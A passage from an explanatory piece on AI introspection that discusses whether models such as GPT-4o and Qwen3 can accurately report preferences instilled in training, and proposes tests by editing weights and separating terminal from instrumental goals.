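Because the shopper experiments used random weights, GPT-4o's accurate answers can't be a script from earlier training. No developer had taught it to say that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. The answers could still be a side effect of the new training, though the comparison of parts inside Qwen3 makes that less likely. A stricter test would be to change the preference directly, by editing the model's internal numbers until its choices changed, and then ask the model for the weights again. If its report changed to match the new choices, the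 report would depend on the preference; otherwise, the model would be repeating a description that was accurate only before the edit.

None of these experiments separates terminal from instrumental goals. Experimenters could recreate the donor's problem in a model by training it on choices in which the quieter condo is always farther from a main road. They could ask the model whether it was choosing for quiet or for distance, then offer it a quiet condo beside a main road and a noisy one far from any. If, across many such pairs of attributes, the model's answer predicted its choice more often than another model's guess did, it would be reporting something that its past behaviour could not have revealed. If copies trained on the same examples chose differently, the training had probably left the goal unsettled, and there would be reason to doubt a confident answer that any of them gave before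 choosing.
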